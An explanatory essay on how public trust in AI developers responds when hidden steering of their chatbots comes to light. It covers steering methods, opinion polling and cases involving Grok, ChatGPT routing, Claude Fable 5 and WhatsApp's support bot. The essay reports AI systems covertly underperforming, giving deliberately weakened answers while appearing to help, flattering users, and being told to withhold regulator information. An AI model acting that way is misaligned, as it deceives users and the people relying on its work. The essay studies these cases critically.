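# Public trust in AI developers after hidden model steering is revealed

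## What hidden steering is and how trust is measured

Hidden steering occurs when a developer deliberately shapes what an AI model says or does without telling users that it is doing so or why. A company might train its chatbot to speak well of the company's products, or have it give weaker help with some kinds of work while appearing to try. Users see only a fluent answer. If a leak, an outside test or the company's own admission reveals the steering, people have to decide how much to keep relying on a company that hid it from them.

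The AI cases date only from 2025 and 2026, so much of the evidence on how people decide whether to trust comes from older institutional deceptions and experiments on trust. That evidence needs careful reading because "steering" and "trust" can each mean several things.

### Where steering enters

A language model writes one fragment of a word at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next fragment, picks one and adds it to the text. The calculation depends on the model's weights (billions of numbers set during training) and on the text in its input. A developer can therefore change the answers by changing the weights, by adding text to the input, by altering the calculation while it runs, or by intervening from outside the model after a question arrives or an answer is drafted.

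Developers set a model's weights by training it on an enormous body of text, then fine-tuning it on a much smaller set of examples. In fine-tuning, people write answers for the model to imitate, or raters score competing answers and an algorithm adjusts the weights to favour those that scored well. Developers can steer the model at both stages. For example, a model will know little about a subject that its developer removed from the training text, and it will tend to praise the developer if the rating guidelines reward such praise. The preference is spread across the weights along with everything else the model has learned, so someone who stole the weights would not find it written there as an instruction. Evidence of steering can leak through guidelines, training sets and internal emails.

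The system prompt is a set of instructions that the developer places before the user's message, usually where the user can't see it. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) describes a ranking with system prompts at the top, user messages below them, and results from web searches and other tools at the bottom. In its example, the model refuses a user's request for a picture of Mario and Luigi because the system prompt forbids copyrighted content. Several parties can write such instructions. The developer sets rules that nobody downstream can override, a business that builds on the model adds its own, and a user's personal settings come last.

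Most providers keep these prompts confidential and tell their models not to reveal them. Neumann and colleagues acknowledge legitimate reasons for this, such as protecting proprietary methods and making safety rules harder to get around. But a system prompt is also the quickest part of a chatbot to change, since an edit takes effect at once and needs no retraining. xAI rewrote the political instructions in its chatbot Grok's prompt several times within one week in July 2025. A user who notices the resulting behavior may well attribute it to the model itself rather than to a recent edit to the prompt.

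A steering vector changes a model's internal activity as it runs. To make a model sound more cautious, an engineer runs it on a few hundred cautious texts and a few hundred bold ones, and records the activity at one layer as a long list of numbers. Subtracting the average for the bold texts from the average for the cautious ones gives a new list, v, that points roughly in the direction of caution. When the model later serves users, software adds αv to the activity at that layer. The number α sets the strength of the steering. A negative value makes the text bolder, and too large a value garbles it. The weights don't change, and the prompt contains nothing unusual. The developer can also apply the vector to some requests and not others.

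A classifier is a separate, usually smaller model that scores a question or draft answer for some property, such as whether it concerns weapons or a competitor. When the score passes a threshold, the surrounding system may refuse openly. It may also pass the question to a weaker model, cut the answer short or add a hidden instruction, and the user then gets a reply that looks like any other. Developers can combine these methods, for instance by using a classifier's score to turn on a steering vector.

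### What it is easily confused with

All commercial models are steered, in that someone chose how they should behave. Much of this steering is public. Anthropic publishes the system prompts of its Claude models, so Neumann and colleagues could document a change from allowing some sexual or violent themes in fiction to ruling out graphic treatments. Users may dislike such a rule, but Anthropic did not hide it from them.

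Steering is hidden when users don't know its purpose. A developer that announces its refusal to help with weapons is not doing hidden steering, even if it keeps the exact wording of the instruction secret. Publishing the whole system prompt does not rule out hidden steering, because the developer may also steer the model through fine-tuning that the prompt does not mention. If a company discloses a filter as a safety measure but also uses it to protect an advertiser, that is hidden steering, since users never learned of the second purpose. It is arguable whether steering is hidden when the company discloses its true purpose on the fortieth page of its terms of service, and public reaction may not follow the legal answer.

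Models also pick up biases that nobody chose, from their training text and from the habits of raters. OpenAI's GPT-4o became markedly sycophantic in 2025, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily, and the company changed the system prompt to reduce the effect. An unintended bias like this is a defect, but it can become something closer to hidden steering if the company discovers it, finds it useful and doesn't disclose it.

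A model can also develop misbehaviour during training against its developer's wishes. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that one of its models did worse work on some safety research without saying so.

A chatbot that gives a thin answer about a rival's product may be following an instruction, reflecting its training text or failing for reasons its developers do not understand. Users can seldom tell which from the answer alone. People who hear of such a case are therefore judging the company's explanation as much as the model's behaviour, and they may not believe a company with a poor reputation even when its explanation is true.

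### Trust as people state it and as they act on it

Stated trust is the trust people report in surveys. Behavioural trust is reliance shown in action, such as using or paying for a product, taking a vaccine, or leaving money in a bank. Trustworthiness is whether an institution deserves that reliance. A developer that steers its models in secret and is never caught may be highly trusted while deserving little trust. A fall in trust after a revelation is therefore not a harm in itself, since the public may be correcting a mistake. Harm occurs when people stop relying on firms that deserve it, or keep relying on one that does not.

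Survey wording can hide the distinction between trust and trustworthiness. On 13 November 2026, the polling firm YouGov asked Americans how trustworthy they rate the leaders of major AI companies (*How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders*, 2026). Although the question uses the word "trustworthy", the answers measure stated trust, because respondents cannot see inside the companies and can report only their impression.

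People's use of AI can rise while their opinion of it worsens, as recently happened in the United States. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), based on a March 2026 poll, reported that use was rising while views soured and trust remained low. The *AI Adoption Report* (2026), from the research organisation NORC, found that the share of US adults who never use AI for personal activities fell from 51% in April 2025 to 38% that November, while the share using it daily rose from 14% to 21%. A company that inferred trust from its traffic would have concluded that confidence was growing, although the poll found no such growth.

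Neither use nor survey answers are a definitive measure of trust. People use tools they distrust because an employer requires it, because the alternatives seem no better, or because the task hardly matters. Use is therefore weak evidence of trust unless people can easily leave. Survey answers are also weak evidence because giving them has no consequences for the respondent, and answers about hypothetical events are weaker still. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) found that 46% of people across 32 countries said they would trust a generative AI tool less if advertisers on the platform influenced its answers. This is about as close as a general poll has come to asking about steering, but it records people's predictions about their own reactions. The question also wasn't about secrecy, so it can't separate dislike of advertising from dislike of being deceived.

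Reactions also depend on what kind of failure people think occurred. Psychologists who study trust call a breach an integrity violation when people attribute it to dishonesty or bad intent, and a competence violation when they attribute it to error or lack of skill. For example, a chatbot might never mention a competitor's product. If the developer shows that an engineer left a test instruction in place by accident, most people will see carelessness. If a memo turns up in which the sales department ordered the omission, they will see deceit, even though the chatbot's answers were identical.

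Hidden steering is deliberate by definition, so people who know the facts should see it as a failure of integrity. Companies have an obvious reason to present it as a failure of competence instead. xAI, for example, blamed "unauthorized changes" to Grok's system prompt, which presents the matter as a lapse of internal control. That explanation may be true, but it would also damage trust less if people respond more harshly to bad intent than to error.

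### Where trust stood at the end of 2026

*Few Americans have confidence in tech company leaders* (Ludwig, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey from November 2026 in which 33% of US adults had confidence in tech leaders to act in the public's best interests, lower than for the other groups Pew asked about. *One in three Americans has confidence in tech company leaders, Pew finds* (2026), from the local news site Fingerlakes1, gives the detailed answers: 4% had a great deal of confidence, 29% a fair amount, 45% little and 22% none. It puts confidence in business leaders in general at 38%, journalists at 52%, the military at 75% and elected officials at 32%. The figure for elected officials conflicts with Pew's statement that tech leaders ranked below the other groups, but the tech question had a margin of error of 2.6 points, so it seems reasonable to treat the two as tied for last.

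Pew's wording concerns motives, so it comes close to measuring belief in integrity. It also covers all technology companies, including those that sell phones or run social networks. In a narrower poll in August 2026, CNBC asked just over 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 34 which of nine executives involved in AI they trusted to act responsibly on the technology. Wilkins (2026) reported in *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately* that 69% did not trust Sam Altman of OpenAI and 70% did not trust Elon Musk. Satya Nadella of Microsoft was the most trusted, at 35%. Young adults are among the more sceptical groups, so these figures probably overstate distrust among Americans as a whole.

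"Responsibly" is a looser term than "best interests", since a firm can fail to act responsibly through either malice or clumsiness. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that 27% trust businesses in general to use AI responsibly, based on the 2026 Bentley University and Gallup survey. Most of those businesses buy AI rather than develop it.

Other well-known polls leave companies out altogether. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five US surveys for the website Our World in Data, taking only those that recruit people at random, because polls that anyone can join sometimes go badly wrong. The questions differ a good deal:

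- Pew asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned or more excited. In June 2026, 52% were more concerned, 9% more excited and 37% equally both.
- Bentley and Gallup ask whether AI does more harm or more good. Nearly four in ten say more harm, and 9% gave the positive answer.
- Quinnipiac also asks about harm and good, and got 55% for harm and 34% for good.
- Ipsos, polling for ABC News and the *Washington Post*, asks whether AI is a good or bad thing for society. "Extremely bad" drew 17% and "extremely good" 2%.
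- The Annenberg Public Policy Center asks what AI will do to the United States over the next decade. In Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*, 42% expected negative effects and 17% positive ones.

Gallup reported 9% and Quinnipiac 34% for much the same opinion, so comparing percentages across pollsters is risky. Roser points out that many people choose a middle answer when a survey offers one. Negative answers outnumber positive ones in all five surveys. But a person can fear AI's effect on jobs and still think OpenAI is honest, so these surveys show the general attitudes toward AI that people would bring to a revelation of hidden steering and are little evidence of trust in any developer.

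Britain looks broadly similar. Only 37% of Britons trust AI-using companies to protect their personal data, according to Ipsos' *The British reserve* (2026), against an average of 47% across 32 countries. In another British survey, described in Global Government Forum's *Great public expectations*, 51% said they did not trust large technology companies to act in the public interest. YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* reported in autumn 2026 that most Britons have a negative opinion of AI firms, but that tobacco and gambling firms are far more unpopular. Trust in AI developers is therefore already low, though it could be lower, and this limits how far a scandal can reduce it.

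### Separating a scandal's effect from the general drift

Public opinion about AI changes for many reasons at once. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) reports that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023 and has stayed within two points of that since. A researcher who measured attitudes before and after a company's scandal in that year could have blamed the scandal for a nationwide shift that was already under way.

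The standard remedy is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group affected by an event with the change over the same period in an unaffected group. Suppose newspapers reveal in March that one developer, Firm A, has been secretly steering its chatbot. Another developer, Firm B, has not done this. A pollster asks about trust in both firms in February and again in April.

| | Trust in February | Trust in April | Change |
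|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A (exposed) | 40% | 28% | −12 points |
| Firm B (not exposed) | 38% | 35% | −3 points |

Trust in Firm A fell 12 points after the scandal. Firm B lost 3 points without any scandal, presumably because the public was cooling on AI in general. Subtracting that drift gives an estimated effect of −12 − (−3) = −9 points. This estimate is valid only if trust in the two firms would have moved in parallel without the news coverage, so that Firm A would have slipped to 37% anyway. The firms need not start at the same level. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the coverage, so researchers usually check whether the two firms moved together in the months before, which requires measuring trust in each company separately and often. The polling firm Morning Consult collects this sort of data. *AI Trust Report 2026* (Laughlin, 2026) describes 700 to 5,000 surveys a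 month for each brand in each country, asking whether people trust the brand to do the right thing.

Sample size matters more here than in an ordinary poll because the estimate combines four uncertain numbers. If each figure in the table came from 1,000 separate respondents, the 9-point loss would have a margin of error of about 6 points.

The comparison also assumes that the scandal did not affect trust in Firm B. Suppose that 2 of Firm B's 3 lost points came from people who read about Firm A and concluded that all chatbot makers do the same. Then the general drift was only 1 point, and the revelation lowered trust in Firm A by 11 points instead of 9. Researchers call such losses among uninvolved parties spillover. The more spillover there is, the more a study that uses rivals for comparison will understate the harm to the exposed firm, and it will miss the harm to the rivals entirely.

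## Hidden steering revealed in AI products so far

Since early 2025, xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta's WhatsApp have had to explain steering that their users did not know about. Headlines exaggerated the secrecy in some cases, where the company had published a description that few users had read. Most of the evidence about trust is what critics wrote in the first few days after the steering was revealed, and the few usage figures could be explained by things other than trust.

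### Grok, February to July 2025

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, and is also available inside X, the social network Musk owns. Musk had promoted it as "maximally truth-seeking". When xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, the system prompt included an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Anyone who asked who was spreading falsehoods on X would get an answer with no sign that those sources had been excluded.

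A user posting as Wyatt Walls published screenshots of the prompt about a week after the launch. VentureBeat reported that Walls also briefly bypassed the instruction and got the model to criticise both men. Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI and its head of engineering, blamed the change on a new employee who had come from OpenAI, "hasn't fully absorbed xAI's culture yet" and had not asked for confirmation before making it. He said that xAI reversed the change once users pointed it out, and that it deliberately left its prompts unprotected so that people could see them.

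The explanation drew criticism. Benjamin De Kraker, a former xAI engineer, asked whether people could change Grok's system prompt without review. An OpenAI engineer objected to managers blaming a subordinate in public, and another user called the account damage control. Babuschkin was in effect asking people who had seen an integrity violation to see a competence violation instead, a lapse in supervision. But the instruction's obvious purpose was to protect two powerful men from criticism. Even if his account was true, it cleared only management of that intent, and in giving it he admitted that one employee could rewrite a public chatbot's political instructions.

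The second episode began on 14 May 2025. People who tagged Grok on X with questions about baseball or television got replies about "white genocide" in South Africa, the false claim that white South Africans face organised extermination. The replies were public, so nobody had to extract a prompt this time. Some replies attributed the subject to instructions from Grok's creators, but this was weak evidence because a chatbot can produce a false explanation as fluently as a true one.

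xAI confirmed the next day that there had been an instruction. It said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt in the early hours of 14 May, telling Grok to give a particular response on a political topic, and that this person had got round the company's review process. Neumann and colleagues attach this explanation to Grok's troubles in July, but xAI gave it in May. The company did not name the person or give a motive. Musk had often spoken publicly about the persecution of white South Africans, so the statement left the most obvious suspicion unanswered.

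xAI then promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. It also promised stricter checks on changes to the prompt and a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock.

The next scandal came less than two months after the new arrangements began. In early July xAI added an instruction to the published prompt that Grok "should not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided it could substantiate them. On 8 July Grok posted antisemitic remarks on X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts and withdrew the instruction. In an apology on 12 July, it blamed an update, live for 16 hours, to code upstream of the chatbot. It said old instructions in that code had made Grok echo the posts it was replying to, including extremist ones.

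This is a weak example of hidden steering, because xAI had published the line about political incorrectness and presumably did not want its product to praise Hitler. But if the company's explanation is right, the instructions that caused the problem came from a part of the system that a reader of the published prompt might not have seen.

The edits continued for another week. According to the record Neumann and colleagues compiled from GitHub, xAI deleted the original line on 9 July and added a softer one on 12 July, under which a response "can be politically incorrect as long as it is well substantiated". On 15 July the company removed a passage that allowed vulgarity and added a rule that Grok's responses "must stem from your independent analysis", not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

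xAI added that last rule in response to a separate complaint. Users of Grok 4, which xAI had released on 9 July, had noticed that the model sometimes searched for Musk's posts before giving an opinion on a controversial question. xAI said that it had not told the model to do so. The model had apparently reasoned that, as xAI's product, it should find out what the company or its owner thought. This explanation is quite plausible, and by the definition used here it would make the behaviour a defect and not hidden steering. But xAI had already blamed a new hire, an unauthorised change and some old code within five months. Although each explanation was believable by itself, accepting all of them meant believing that a chatbot owned by Musk kept drifting towards his politics by accident.

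It is hard to say how much trust xAI lost. VentureBeat warned after the February episode that businesses wanting a politically neutral model might find Grok unsuitable, but this was a prediction. Usage figures from July would be difficult to interpret because xAI launched a much better model the day after the worst posts. Most young Americans in a CNBC poll distrusted Musk, but the poll came more than a year later, when respondents could also judge him by his politics and his other companies.

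On 14 July 2025, six days after the "MechaHitler" posts, the US Department of Defense announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million, alongside similar contracts with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The department had presumably settled the terms before the scandal, so the announcement indicates only that the posts didn't make it pull out. Government buyers also test products and negotiate safeguards, which ordinary users can't do.

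### OpenAI's model switching, September 2025

OpenAI's case involved the choice of model rather than the content of an instruction. Paying ChatGPT users could choose their model, and many were strongly attached to GPT-4o, which they found warmer than its successor, GPT-5. In late September 2025, some of them noticed that replies to emotional messages had changed in tone. They checked the technical data accompanying the replies and found that a different model had written them, although the menu still showed GPT-4o.

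Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied on 27 September that OpenAI was testing a safety system. The system could send messages on sensitive or emotional subjects to a model that OpenAI considered better suited to them. It switched models for individual messages, and ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked. OpenAI had announced the general plan in a blog post in early September, after reports that ChatGPT had given harmful replies to people in acute distress.

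OpenAI had disclosed the purpose of the routing but did not tell users when it switched them to another model. Users who had read the blog post knew that some conversations would be switched, but not which of their own. Users who had not read it believed they were talking to the model they had chosen and paid for. Many of the complaints were about being treated like children, and a notice on the screen would not have addressed that objection. OpenAI defended the routing and kept it.

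OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's weekly users rose from about 700 million in August 2025 to 800 million in early October. This growth is weak evidence of how people who felt deceived responded, because those who cared which model answered them were a small part of the total. Even 100,000 departures would not show up in figures rounded to the nearest hundred million.

### Claude Fable 5, June 2026

Anthropic's case is the clearest example of a developer deciding in advance to weaken a model's help without telling the user. On 9 June 2026, the company released Claude Fable 5, the first model in its most powerful class available to the public. Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to selected partners, but has additional safeguards. Three of these safeguards were visible to users. If a classifier detected a request about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry,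 or distillation (training a rival model on Claude's answers), an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user saw a notice saying so.

A fourth safeguard covered the development of frontier language models, the most capable ones. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quoted the original passage from the system card, the document in which Anthropic describes a new model's abilities and risks. The passage gave three examples of this work: systems for preparing a model's initial training, systems for spreading training across many machines, and the design of specialised AI chips. For such requests, the safeguard would "not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would "not fall back to a different model" but would keep responding and give less effective help.

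Anthropic said it could modify the prompt, apply a steering vector, or use parameter-efficient fine-tuning, in which engineers train a small set of additional weights without changing the model's main ones. Software can switch on the additional weights for certain requests. With all three methods, the user still gets a fluent reply from the model they selected.

Accounts of the case disagree on how the answers were weakened. In *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, published in *Fortune*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) wrote that Fable 5 would "default to a less capable model", which describes a silent version of the visible safeguards. The original passage rules that out, as does the revised *System Card* (2026), where Anthropic states that the first version "involved runtime modification of Claude's capabilities". The same section mentions that early prototypes made the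 model fail repeatedly in its reasoning, to the point of apparent distress, and that the version Anthropic launched did not increase such signs. The intervention therefore weakened Fable 5's own answers instead of passing requests to a less capable model. The current system card describes the replacement, which may be how the confusion arose.

The company estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The effect on those organisations could still have been large. If all the affected requests came from 0.1% of organisations, and these sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would have affected about 30% of their requests. The real share was probably lower, because AI developers probably send much more traffic than the average customer.

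Anthropic itself disclosed the covert limits on Claude Fable 5 in a passage of a 319-page document, and outsiders found it within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) describes a backlash that included both open-source researchers who had long criticised the company and AI safety experts who usually side with it. Reading the passage would not have helped users much, because they could not tell which answers had been weakened.

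Anthropic said it was concerned about speeding up AI development and feared that Claude would help other developers build systems as dangerous as its own without matching safeguards. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to build competing models, but the company argued that a technical barrier would stop those most willing to break the terms. This explains why Anthropic restricted the help, but not why the restriction had to be secret. The most likely explanation is that a determined rival could learn from a visible refusal how to reword the request. Secrecy has a real advantage there, but it also prevents an honest researcher from discovering that the classifier has made a mistake.

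Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, argued against the policy in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. He accepted the visible safeguards in principle, finding them frustrating but consistent and well within the company's rights, and asked why Anthropic had not used the same kind of classifier for AI research. He called an AI model that becomes less intelligent without notifying him "categorically misaligned" and said he could not trust the best model in the world in his own professional field. He also thought the policy had more to do with protecting Anthropic's lead than with safety.

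In a post that Goldman quoted, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on science and technology, called the policy "secret sabotage" and said it greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety had been "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". The programmer Simon Willison objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to slow down research that might conflict with its developer's goals.

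Other critics objected to the restriction whether or not users could see it. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI argued that the laboratory with the best model was reserving it for its own frontier research while promising to sabotage everyone else's. He said this would concentrate power without slowing frontier research. Behnam Neyshabur, who had helped lead work on an AI scientist at Anthropic, suggested that the model would become "a bit dumb" for medical researchers when their work involved AI.

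*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the system card, is more sympathetic to Anthropic. It argues that the company was entitled to keep rivals from using its model to build their own, even for partly competitive reasons, but that hiding the restriction was a serious mistake. It seems right to me that the damage came from hiding it.

Users grumbled about the visible safeguards, but the scandal was over the hidden one, even though it interfered with far less work. According to the launch announcement that Lambert quoted, fewer than 5% of Fable sessions involved a fallback. That upper limit is more than a hundred times the 0.03% of traffic that the hidden safeguard affected, though sessions and traffic are different units.

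Part of the explanation is that many more people had reason to doubt an answer than received a weakened one. Every model sometimes gives a poor answer to a hard question. Before 9 June, a researcher who got one would have blamed the model's limits or the wording of the question. After reading the system card, the same researcher had to consider that Anthropic might have weakened the answer on purpose, and had no way to check.

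Anthropic backed down on 10 June, one day after the release. "We made the wrong tradeoff, and we apologize for not getting the balance right," a spokesperson told *Fortune*. The company did not blame an employee or a software fault, which would have been hard to do after describing the policy in its own document. It kept the restriction but made it visible. In Anthropic's apps, a flagged request now goes to the latest Opus model, and the user learns which model answered. Programmers who connect their own software to Claude get a refusal with a stated reason, unless they have opted in to an automatic fallback. Anthropic published the revised system card on 11 June with a list of the changes.

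The spokesperson also warned that users might see more false alarms while the company refined its classifiers. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that Anthropic had added a new argument, that the safeguards protected an American lead in advanced chips, for example by keeping foreign adversaries from using Claude to optimise their own. This argument fits the reference to chip design in the original passage, but national security does not appear in the excerpts that Willison and Lambert published. Readers who already suspected commercial motives had no particular reason to find this argument reassuring.

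Lambert added a note to his article on 11 June, crediting Anthropic for the quick change but writing that it "does not fully address the trust that has been broken". This is direct testimony that a fast and fairly complete reversal left some distrust. It comes from one well-informed critic with a professional stake in open models, two days after the event, so we can't infer from it how common the distrust was or whether it lasted.

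Usage figures would not settle whether the hidden safeguard reduced trust in Anthropic either. On 12 June, Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers after a US export-control directive ordered it to suspend access by foreign nationals, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports that customers got Fable 5 back on 1 July. The model had been available for only about three days before it was withdrawn for nearly three weeks, for reasons unrelated to the hidden safeguard. Customers who left Anthropic that summer might have been angry about the secrecy, or might just have needed a model they could use. Anthropic was also still a private company, so it had no public share price to track.

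### WhatsApp's help pages, October 2026

WhatsApp steered its customer support chatbot with instructions written into the code of its public help pages, where a browser would not display them. In *WhatsApp's Hidden Notes Told AI Not to Recommend a Regulator*, Saltman (2026) described how his company, Redact, came across the text on 8 October. Redact then read all 545 pages linked from WhatsApp's help centre and counted 102 hidden blocks on 80 of them.

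Most of the blocks were routine, but two were harder to defend. The routine ones cleared up words that people confuse, sent questions to the right page or described paid plans, and one protected users by telling the chatbot never to suggest entering a false age.

One of these was on the page about deleting an account. WhatsApp lets people delete an account only from inside the app on their main phone, so someone who has lost the phone or the number can't do it. The visible text said WhatsApp would delete the account anyway, 30 days after deactivation or, for inactive accounts, generally after 120 days (365 in the United States). The hidden text repeated these periods and continued: "Do not recommend contacting any Data Protection Authority, regulator, or supervisory authority." It also told the chatbot not to suggest asking WhatsApp to delete the account manually or trying another phone with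 an active number, so the only advice left was to wait.

The other block of instructions was on the page about reporting and blocking. Once a user mentioned a lawyer, a lawsuit or a court, the chatbot was not to discuss WhatsApp's liability or cite its terms. It was also to avoid privacy laws such as the EU's GDPR, even if the user had raised them, and to refer legal matters to a qualified professional.

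The Hacker News' *WhatsApp Hid Instructions in Help Pages* (2026) compared the instructions with WhatsApp's privacy policy for Europe. The policy tells users about their right under the GDPR to complain to the Irish Data Protection Commission or another competent authority. But WhatsApp instructed its chatbot not to recommend a regulator to people who were stuck and asking for help.

The hidden text was still there on the evening of 15 October but had gone from all 80 pages by the early hours of 18 October. Saltman published his findings the next day, and *WIRED* reported on them at the same time. *WhatsApp help pages hid 102 AI orders, one barring regulator referrals* (Rijo, 2026) also covered the story that day, though largely from Saltman's account. Redact sells software that deletes people's data from online services, so it stands to gain from a story about how hard deletion is. However,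 the basic facts don't depend on Redact's account. The Internet Archive, which stores old copies of web pages, has a version of the deletion page from 9 October with the text and one from 18 October without it, and WhatsApp did not dispute that the instructions were its own.

WhatsApp told *WIRED* that the instructions were meant for its support chatbot and had appeared in the help pages because of a bug, which it had fixed. It said it wanted its chatbots to give the best advice about WhatsApp and "not to offer legal advice". The bug explains how outsiders saw the instructions, but not why WhatsApp wrote them. Avoiding legal advice is a reasonable defence of the block on lawsuits, since a chatbot that misstates the law can harm both the user and the company. It is a much weaker defence of the block on regulators, because telling someone that a complaints body exists is hardly legal advice,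 and WhatsApp's own privacy policy mentions one.

WhatsApp's fix removed the text from pages that the public can inspect. If the bug was only that the text appeared there, the chatbot could still be receiving the same instructions by another route. It is also not known whether the chatbot ever followed them, because Redact had read the instructions but not the chatbot's answers, as The Hacker News pointed out. The case is good evidence of what WhatsApp intended, but it does not show how many people missed a chance to complain.

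The hidden instruction's effect on trust would be hard to detect in WhatsApp's user numbers. People use the service because their friends and relatives do, and someone who learns that its support chatbot is instructed not to mention regulators can't move a family group to another app alone. A better measure would be whether people with a problem still accept the chatbot's answer or check it elsewhere, but only WhatsApp can see whether they accept it.

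## Four views of what a revelation would do

Nobody has good measurements of trust from before and after these episodes, so predictions about the next revelation rely mostly on older research. Some people expect deep and lasting damage, while others expect a few bad weeks and little change in what people use. Management scholars who study scandals think the company's response matters most. Some philosophers and security experts doubt that a fall in trust would be bad. Most of the research behind these views concerns nuclear plants, corrupt officials, privacy and misbehaving employers, and applying it to chatbots takes some guesswork.

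### A deep and lasting loss

Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studies how people judge risk, argued in *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy* (1993) that trust is much easier to destroy than to create. He asked 103 students to imagine a nuclear power plant in their community and to rate how much each of 45 news items would raise or lower their trust in its managers. They rated bad news as having a much larger effect than good news. For example, a cover-up of a safety problem would lower their trust far more than a year without any problems would raise it. The only good news with a large effect was the creation of a local board with legal power to shut the plant down.

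Slovic gave several reasons why trust is easier to destroy than to create. Lies and accidents are specific events that newspapers can report, while good conduct is mostly uneventful. People also give bad news more weight than good news and find its sources more credible. Once they distrust someone, they avoid dealings that might change their minds and interpret new facts in light of that distrust.

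The students in Slovic's study were predicting their own reactions to imaginary news, which is weak evidence of what people do. But Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, found the same pattern outside nuclear power when they asked 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) reports two surveys, on nuclear power and the food supply, in which people's existing trust in the industry also affected how they took the news. Customers who already trust an AI company may therefore be more forgiving than Slovic's argument suggests.

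The asymmetry should be especially strong for dishonesty. *Trust Repair After an Organization-Level Failure* (Gillespie and Dietz, 2009) explains why, drawing on work by the psychologists Reeder and Brewer. Playing a difficult sonata well is strong evidence of a pianist's skill, because a bad pianist couldn't do it, whereas a poor performance may only mean that a good pianist had a bad night. For honesty, the bad act is the stronger evidence. Dishonest people tell the truth whenever it suits them, so a deliberate lie reveals much more about character than a truthful statement does.

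A good record can be weak evidence that a developer isn't secretly weakening answers. Anthropic estimated that its hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5 affected 0.03% of traffic. Suppose one developer never weakens an answer, another secretly weakens 0.03% of them, and a customer can recognise a normal answer. Each normal answer multiplies the odds that the customer is dealing with the first developer by only 1/0.9997, or about 1.0003. The customer would need roughly 2,300 normal answers to double those odds, while a single leaked document could reveal which developer it is.

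In *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (1993; journal version 1996), the economist Jean Tirole offered a reason why suspicion might outlast the people who caused it. The paper is mainly about corruption, but its model can also describe suppliers and their customers.

In each period, a supplier meets a new customer, who offers it either a delicate job or a safe one. The delicate job is worth more if the supplier is honest and goes badly if it cheats. For an AI developer, the delicate job might be research that the customer can't check, and the safe one a letter that anyone can proofread. Some suppliers never cheat, some always do, and the rest are opportunists who cheat when they benefit from it. Customers can't tell which type they are dealing with. If a supplier has cheated before, each new customer knows this only with probability x.

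An opportunist earns B from the delicate job and b from the safe one, and cheating adds G to either. Future earnings count for less than present ones, by a factor δ for each period of waiting. If customers trust every supplier with an apparently clean record, opportunists will stay honest as long as

G < xδ(B − b).

The right-hand side is what an opportunist expects to lose next period if a customer learns of its cheating and offers only the safe job. If B is 10, b is 4, x is 0.5 and δ is 0.9, that loss is 2.7, so the opportunist won't cheat for a gain of 2. But if customers trust nobody, it gets the safe job whether or not its record is clean. Honesty then earns it nothing extra and cheating still adds 2, so it cheats, which justifies the customers' suspicion. The same suppliers and customers can therefore settle into either trust or distrust.

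Tirole then makes cheating extremely profitable for a single period, so that every opportunist in business cheats. When the temptation returns to normal, the cheats carry on, because they already have something to hide and, in this version of the model, further cheating doesn't make exposure more likely. New suppliers arrive with clean records, but customers can't tell them from old cheats who have escaped notice, and offer both the safe job. To stay honest, a newcomer would have to give up G in every period until customers stopped being suspicious. If that would take long enough, it cheats too. This keeps the number of cheats high, so later newcomers face the same suspicion and also cheat. A crackdown lasting one period doesn't help, because it ends before customers have reason to trust anyone again.

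This trap should be less likely in the AI market than in the model. A scandal at one developer doesn't corrupt every opportunist at once, as Tirole's shock does. Customers also know the big developers by name and can tell Anthropic's record from xAI's. But x is probably low for hidden steering, because users can't see it in an answer. If x were 0.3 in the example above, the expected loss would fall to 1.62, and a gain of 2 would tempt an opportunist even in a trusting market.

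Tirole also applied the idea inside a single firm. A car buyer doesn't know the engineer who designed the car and relies on the manufacturer to dismiss bad engineers. Grok's users were in a similar position in May 2025, when xAI blamed an unauthorised change on a person it didn't name. They had to trust the company to deal with whoever was responsible.

A couple of days after that episode began, Renée DiResta, who studies online propaganda, wrote about it in *We're all trying to find the guy who did this*. She argued that trust depends on the public believing that owners are not quietly steering AI systems to suit their "personal whims and political impulses". She compared Grok with Google's Gemini, whose image generator had produced black Founding Fathers and Asian Nazi soldiers in early 2024, apparently because Google had overcorrected for bias. Musk had attacked Google for imposing its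 politics, and DiResta thought xAI had now done what he had accused Google of doing.

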